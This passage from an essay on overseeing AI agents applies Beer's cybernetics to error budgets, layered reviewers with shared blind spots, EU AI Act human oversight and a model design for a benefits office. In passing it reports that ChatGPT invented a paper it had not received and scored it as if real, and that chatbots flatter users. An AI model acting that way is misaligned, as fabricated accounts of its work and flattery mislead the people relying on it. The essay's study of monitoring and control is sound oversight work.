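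The framework also ties the agents' freedom to an error budget. If the target is 99 percent correct and the agents make 10,000 decisions, they may make 100 errors. As they use up this allowance, more of their work goes to people. Like the American reporting deadlines, though, the budget applies only to what somebody finds, so a team that looks less hard for errors will keep more freedom for its agents.

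Three studies of public evidence support the framework's diagnosis. The first classified 62 incidents involving AI agents and found that 82 percent included failures at more than one of the four layers. AI models did the first round of classification, and a human author settled disagreements. The second study found that none of 22 tools for managing agents fully covered interactions between agents. The third scored deployments at 35 companies and placed all of them in the lowest maturity band. This result is weak because the scoring treated anything a company had not published as something it did not do.

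Two of the framework's predictions failed, which is some evidence that the studies were not rigged. But none of the studies tested whether a company that adopts CASE has fewer accidents. The paper recommends independent trials in several organisations.

### Nested systems and competing corrections

*Pathways to AGI* (May 2026) uses Beer's model to diagnose AI systems but does not offer a design for controlling them. It attributes chatbots' tendency to flatter users to a weak System 5, because a system with a settled identity would not give it up to please someone. It attributes vulnerability to malicious instructions hidden in documents to poor coordination and control, Systems 2 and 3. It treats incident reports and emergency off-switches as algedonic signals, and warns that they fail when they are slow or politically inconvenient.

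These readings are suggestive but, like Beer's original model, hard to refute, and the paper contains no test that could show them to be wrong. Its most practical point is that a state that depends on a foreign company's AI for essential services needs audit rights and a fallback, because without them it can't control the AI it relies on.

Some people in AI safety have also tried to restate Beer's model in the mathematics of active inference, a theory that describes an agent as reducing the gap between what it expects and what it observes. In their version, each level passes targets to the level below and errors to the level above. They acknowledge that the restatement is approximate, and they report no tests on AI agents. Their work draws attention to System 2, which most designs for overseeing AI neglect.

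Suppose two offices share a workload, and the first has 100 more claims waiting than the second. Moving 50 would balance them. An agent in each office sees the gap and moves 55 to be safe. Together they move 110, so the second office now has 120 more claims than the first. If they both repeat this, the gap grows to 144 the other way, and then to about 173. Each agent's correction is sensible on its own, so an overseer who checked only one agent would find little wrong. A shared rule about which office moves the claims would prevent this.

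### ChatGPT as a university's internal reviewer

*Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* applied a model to real material. The British government periodically grades university research from one star to four. Only work with three or four stars earns funding, which totals about £2 billion a year in England. Universities therefore grade their own papers first to decide which to submit. Review groups accounted for an estimated 34 percent, or about £146 million, of the £430 million universities spent preparing for the 2021 exercise.

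The researchers gave ChatGPT 822 business and management papers that 11 institutions had submitted in 2021. It scored each paper five times for rigour, originality and significance on a 100-point scale, and the researchers averaged the results. They had to tell it to be "hypercritical" because its first scores were too high.

They could not compare these scores with each paper's official grade, because the assessors had destroyed the individual grades. Instead, they estimated the score boundaries between grades from the percentage of each institution's papers that had received each grade. If a university had submitted 50 papers and 20 percent had received four stars, they placed the four-star boundary just below ChatGPT's tenth-highest score for that university. Averaged across the institutions, the boundaries were about 49, 59 and 69.

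This method guarantees that ChatGPT's percentages match the official ones at each university, even if it has put the wrong papers at the top. The spread of the boundaries is more informative. The four-star boundary ranged from about 63 at one institution to 77 at another, so a paper with a score of 70 would have had four stars at the first and three at the second. Had ChatGPT and the human assessors agreed closely, the boundaries should have been much closer together. (The researchers suggest that the human assessors' biases might explain part of the difference, which is possible.)

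Two universities had sometimes submitted the same paper, which allowed a further check. ChatGPT gave the same grade both times in 15 of 18 such pairs. In two of the other three, the grades fell on either side of the line between two and three stars, where funding begins. The study concludes that this suggests 90 percent confidence in selecting papers by AI alone. But the pairs measure only whether ChatGPT grades the same paper consistently, not whether the grade is right.

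The study places ChatGPT in System 3, the level that controls daily operations, and concludes that this substitution causes no loss of integrity in the wider system. That claim goes well beyond the evidence, because no university used ChatGPT for a live decision. The evidence better supports using ChatGPT to flag papers for human review when its five scores for a paper disagree. For about a quarter of the papers, the highest and lowest scores were more than seven points apart, while the entire three-star range was about ten points wide.

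In early testing, the public version of ChatGPT sometimes failed to receive the paper it was asked to score, invented one and gave it a plausible score. This matters for any AI overseer, because a university that kept only the scores would not have noticed the error. The researchers asked for a short commentary with every score so that they could tell whether ChatGPT had read the right document.

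### Two hundred components that each passed

Checking each agent separately can miss a fault that appears only in the agents' combined results. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) describes a simulation of 200 components of a bank's lending system, which judged applicants from two groups who were equally likely to repay. One group had short credit records, so the bank's estimates for its members were less certain.

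Each component started with an estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness and subtracted a penalty for uncertainty:

score = estimate − caution × uncertainty

The table shows two applicants with the same estimate, 0.60. The uncertainties come from the study, and the pass mark of 0.35 is invented.

| | Uncertainty | Score at caution 0.3 | Score at caution 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit record | 0.30 | 0.510 | 0.450 |
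| Short credit record | 0.65 | 0.405 | 0.275 |

Both applicants get the loan at the lower level of caution, but only the one with the long record gets it at the higher level. The bank's fairness check tested whether two applicants with the same final score received the same decision, and every component always passed. The unfairness came from the penalty, which was already included in that score.

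All the components responded to the same signal about loan losses and grew more cautious together. Over 400 steps, the gap between the two groups' approval rates rose from 5 to 41 percentage points. The researchers then added a monitor that tracked the gap. When the gap exceeded 5 points, the monitor reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and pushed the rest back towards the limit. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

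The first half of the result is stronger. This one clear example is enough to prove that a system can pass every local check and still be unfair as a whole. The second half is much less certain, because the components were simple formulas, not language models, and the monitor could see the true gap immediately. A real bank may not know which group an applicant belongs to, and its correction would arrive late and cost money. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work at the Spanish bank Santander, make these points themselves and acknowledge that a bank has an incentive to find that its own controls work.

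They also cite Beer for the idea of watching a whole population of agents, and they tested a measure that compares the agents' mix of decisions with the mix the bank expects. In their second simulation, it gave a median of 65 steps' warning before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only forbidden actions. But the researchers had written the simulation so that harmless changes always came first, which nearly guaranteed this result. The measure would also miss an office that refused the wrong people while its overall mix of decisions stayed normal.

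### The arithmetic of layers

The usual argument for several layers of oversight is that one layer will catch what another misses. If three reviewers each miss 20 percent of faults, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.8 percent of the faults (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

Suppose that each reviewer still misses 20 percent, but that half of those faults are invisible to all three, perhaps because the reviewers run on the same model. Out of 1,000 faults, 100 are invisible to everyone. Each reviewer also misses 100 of the other 900, or one in nine. If these other misses are independent, all three reviewers miss just over one of the 900 (900 ÷ 729). In total, about 101 faults get through, or 10.1 percent.

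| Reviewers | Faults that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| Three, fully independent | 0.8% |
| Three with a shared blind spot | 10.1% |
| Four with the same blind spot | 10.0% |
| Two with the blind spot, and one independent | 2.2% |

Adding a fourth reviewer of the same kind barely reduces the number of missed faults, but replacing one of the three with an independent reviewer who is no better at the job cuts that number by more than three-quarters. An AI company that wants to improve its oversight should therefore fund a different kind of overseer before adding another layer. In practice no overseer is fully independent, because models from competing companies learn from much of the same text and people read the same guidance.

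Detecting a fault helps only if the alarm reaches the top, which is the argument for the bypass in CASE. If each of four levels passes an alarm on with probability 0.8, the alarm reaches the top 0.8⁴ = 41 percent of the time. A direct line that works 80 percent of the time would nearly double that, and using both routes would raise it to about 88 percent if they fail independently.

But the four levels also stop false alarms. If each level stops half of them, about 63 out of 1,000 reach the top. A bypass would deliver all 1,000, and the executive would soon stop reading them. A bypass therefore works best for a short list of serious events that are easy to verify.

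The 41 percent figure also assumes that the levels decide independently. Robodebt's warnings passed through departments that all had reason to protect the same promised savings, so their officials were likely to stop the same warnings. An outside body without that motive is more useful in such a case than a faster route to the same minister.

### What people can be expected to catch

Most designs put a person at the end of the chain, and the European Union's AI Act will soon require this for high-risk systems, which include software for deciding who may receive public benefits. Under *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, and override or disregard that output. They must also be able to bring it to a halt "in a safe state". The provider must enable them to remain aware of automation bias,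 the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, the date *The CASE Framework* still gives. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new date for these systems as 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in regulated products has until August 2028.

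Systems already in use on the new date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A benefits agency that installs its software in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies. Under the same amendment, companies and agencies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, but they must still take measures to support that understanding.

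There are good reasons to doubt that awareness of automation bias will be enough to prevent it. The bias is well documented in aviation, where people with an automated aid tend to miss faults that the aid fails to flag, including some they would have noticed without it. Research on government algorithms has found that officials often cannot do the checking that policy expects of them, and that their presence can make a faulty system look acceptable. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law concentrates on the companies that provide AI and does not deal adequately with design and working conditions as causes of the bias. An official who has only two minutes per case may approve nearly everything despite knowing about the bias.

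An agency could easily fail to notice that an official is approving the software's decisions without reading them. If 1 percent of the decisions are wrong, an official who approves them all will be right 99 percent of the time. The agency would learn more by planting decisions it knows are wrong and seeing whether the official rejects them, as an auditor could do with a company's transcripts.

People also lose the skill needed for oversight when they stop using it. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues point out that a credit analyst who has not exercised judgement for years cannot meaningfully review a credit agent's work. They propose measuring staff competence before automation begins, then requiring regular practice on realistic cases. This seems more useful than a warning about bias, but they have not tested it either.

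### An illustrative benefits office

Suppose a country uses AI agents to decide 10,000 benefit claims each week. About 1,500 decisions go against the claimant, by refusing a claim, cutting a payment or demanding money back. The agents may approve a claim on their own, but an adverse decision takes effect only after a caseworker examines the evidence and signs the decision. A claimant's failure to reply never counts as proof of a debt.

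The design has five levels. Its numbers are invented, and a real office would need to adjust them.

| Level | Who sets its goals | Who sees the raw records | What triggers an alarm | Who can suspend the agents | Where a claimant appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | The agency, in published rules | The claimant (own file), local office, agency and inspectorate | A checking model from another supplier disagrees | A caseworker, for one claim | To a caseworker who can change the decision |
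| Local office | The agency | Office staff, agency and inspectorate | More than 5% of sampled decisions are wrong, overall or for any group | The manager, for that office | To a second caseworker who has not seen the case |
| National agency | The minister, within limits set by law | Agency staff and inspectorate | An office has not fixed a fault within five working days | The agency's head, nationwide | To an independent tribunal |
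| Inspectorate | The legislature | Inspectors, and auditors whom the legislature appoints | Two appeals succeed against the same rule, or records go missing | The chief inspector, for 60 days | To the inspectorate, if a fault affects many people |
| Legislature and courts | Voters and the constitution | Either can demand any record | The agency has not answered an inspector's public report within 30 days | A court or a new law | To a court, on a point of law |

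Most alarms go first to the local office, which has five working days to fix a fault before the agency is told, much as Beer intended for factories. The five days begin when the sampled figures cross the limit, whether or not a manager has noticed. Missing records and a second successful appeal against the same rule go straight to the inspectorate. Both are rare and easy to verify, so they should not overwhelm the inspectors with false alarms.

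Each week, caseworkers decide a sample of 200 claims from scratch, without seeing the agents' answers. This keeps the staff in practice and measures the agents' errors. But a random sample can miss a problem that affects a small group. Suppose seasonal workers make 2 percent of claims and the agents get half of those claims wrong. That adds only one percentage point to the overall error rate, and a random sample of 200 would include about four of the group's claims, too few to tell a pattern from bad luck. Reserving 50 places in the sample for seasonal workers would turn up about 25 errors in the first week. However, the agency can only reserve places for groups it has thought of, and appeals may be the only way to discover the others.

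If a caseworker can properly review ten adverse decisions a day, the office needs 30 people for the 1,500 it makes each week. A caseworker can decide perhaps four claims a day from scratch, so the sample needs another ten people. Deciding every claim by hand would take 500. A future government will be tempted to save more by cutting the 30 reviewers to ten, who would then have 15 minutes for each case instead of 45.

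The design therefore caps each reviewer at 50 cases a week. Cases above the cap wait, and existing claimants keep their payments in the meantime. New claimants receive a provisional payment after two weeks. Understaffing then costs the agency money rather than costing claimants their income, which reverses the incentives under Robodebt.

The same rule provides the "safe state" that Article 14 requires. Stopping a benefits system could leave people without food, so when an official suspends the agents, payments continue at the last lawful rate until people have sorted out the problem. This makes officials more willing to suspend the agents, although the state will overpay some people and may never recover the money.

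If the agents refuse a fruit picker's claim because they have spread her summer wages over the whole year, the caseworker who reviews the refusal should notice the error. If the caseworker signs anyway, the fruit picker appeals and wins. When a second person wins against the same rule, the inspectorate hears of it directly, and the agency has 30 days either to correct every claim the rule affected or to challenge the ruling in open court. Under this design, the tribunal decisions of 2017 would probably have forced Robodebt's income averaging into court two years earlier.

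The software writes a copy of its records directly to the inspectors' computers, so the inspectors do not depend on the agency to send them. These records would not have revealed Robodebt's most important document, the legal advice of 2014, because it was in a department's files, not in the record of any claim. The law would also have to require the agency to hand over its legal advice, with penalties for officials who withhold it.

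### Who oversees the last overseer

If every overseer needs another above it, the levels never end. Adding levels also catches few additional errors, because overseers with shared blind spots miss the same things. The benefits office avoids endless levels by making oversight circular. The inspectorate answers to the legislature, courts can overrule both, and voters, including the claimants, elect the legislature. Each claimant also holds a complete copy of her own file, so she can check the office's account of her case without its permission.

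A loop can still be weak. The claimants in this country might be 3 percent of voters, and the rest may not care how the office treats them or may want it to be harsher, so elections protect claimants badly. Courts protect them better, but they are slow and need someone to bring a case. The design should therefore include funding for claimants' lawyers whenever the inspectorate finds that a fault has affected many people. The amended AI Act also helps a little by letting public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents through the authorities that enforce the Act.

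The loop also doesn't settle what the office is for. Claimants can contest mistakes in applying the rules, but if the legislature chooses to set very low benefits, people can go hungry even when every level works perfectly. Ulrich's objection that workers had no part in choosing Cybersyn's purposes also applies here. Claimants would have some say if a panel of them, chosen by lot, had the right to put a proposal to a vote in the legislature each year, though the legislature could reject it.

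### If someone captures the top

Suppose a government wants to cut spending quickly, without scrutiny from the inspectorate and the tribunal. If different bodies chose the head of the agency, the chief inspector and the president of the tribunal, and each had a one in five chance of being a loyalist, the chance that all three were loyalists would be 0.8 percent. If one minister appoints all three, it could be close to 20 percent, because a minister who wants one loyalist will probably want three. The same calculation applies to reviewers with a shared blind spot. It supports separate appointments, fixed terms that end at different times, and a budget for the inspectorate that the agency's minister cannot cut.

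A majority in the legislature could still abolish the inspectorate by passing a law, though it would have to do so in public, and a court might object. Where the government also controls the courts, the design would mostly produce better records of what went wrong.

The company that supplies the agents could capture the office without appointing anybody. If its model decides the claims, checks the decisions and searches the inspectors' records, a single fault could affect all three levels. The design requires different suppliers for these jobs, which reduces the risk but leaves the agency dependent on all of them. The agency's 40 caseworkers could decide about 800 claims a week by hand, or 8 percent of the total. The country could suspend the agents for a few weeks, but it could not do without them unless it first hired and trained several hundred people.
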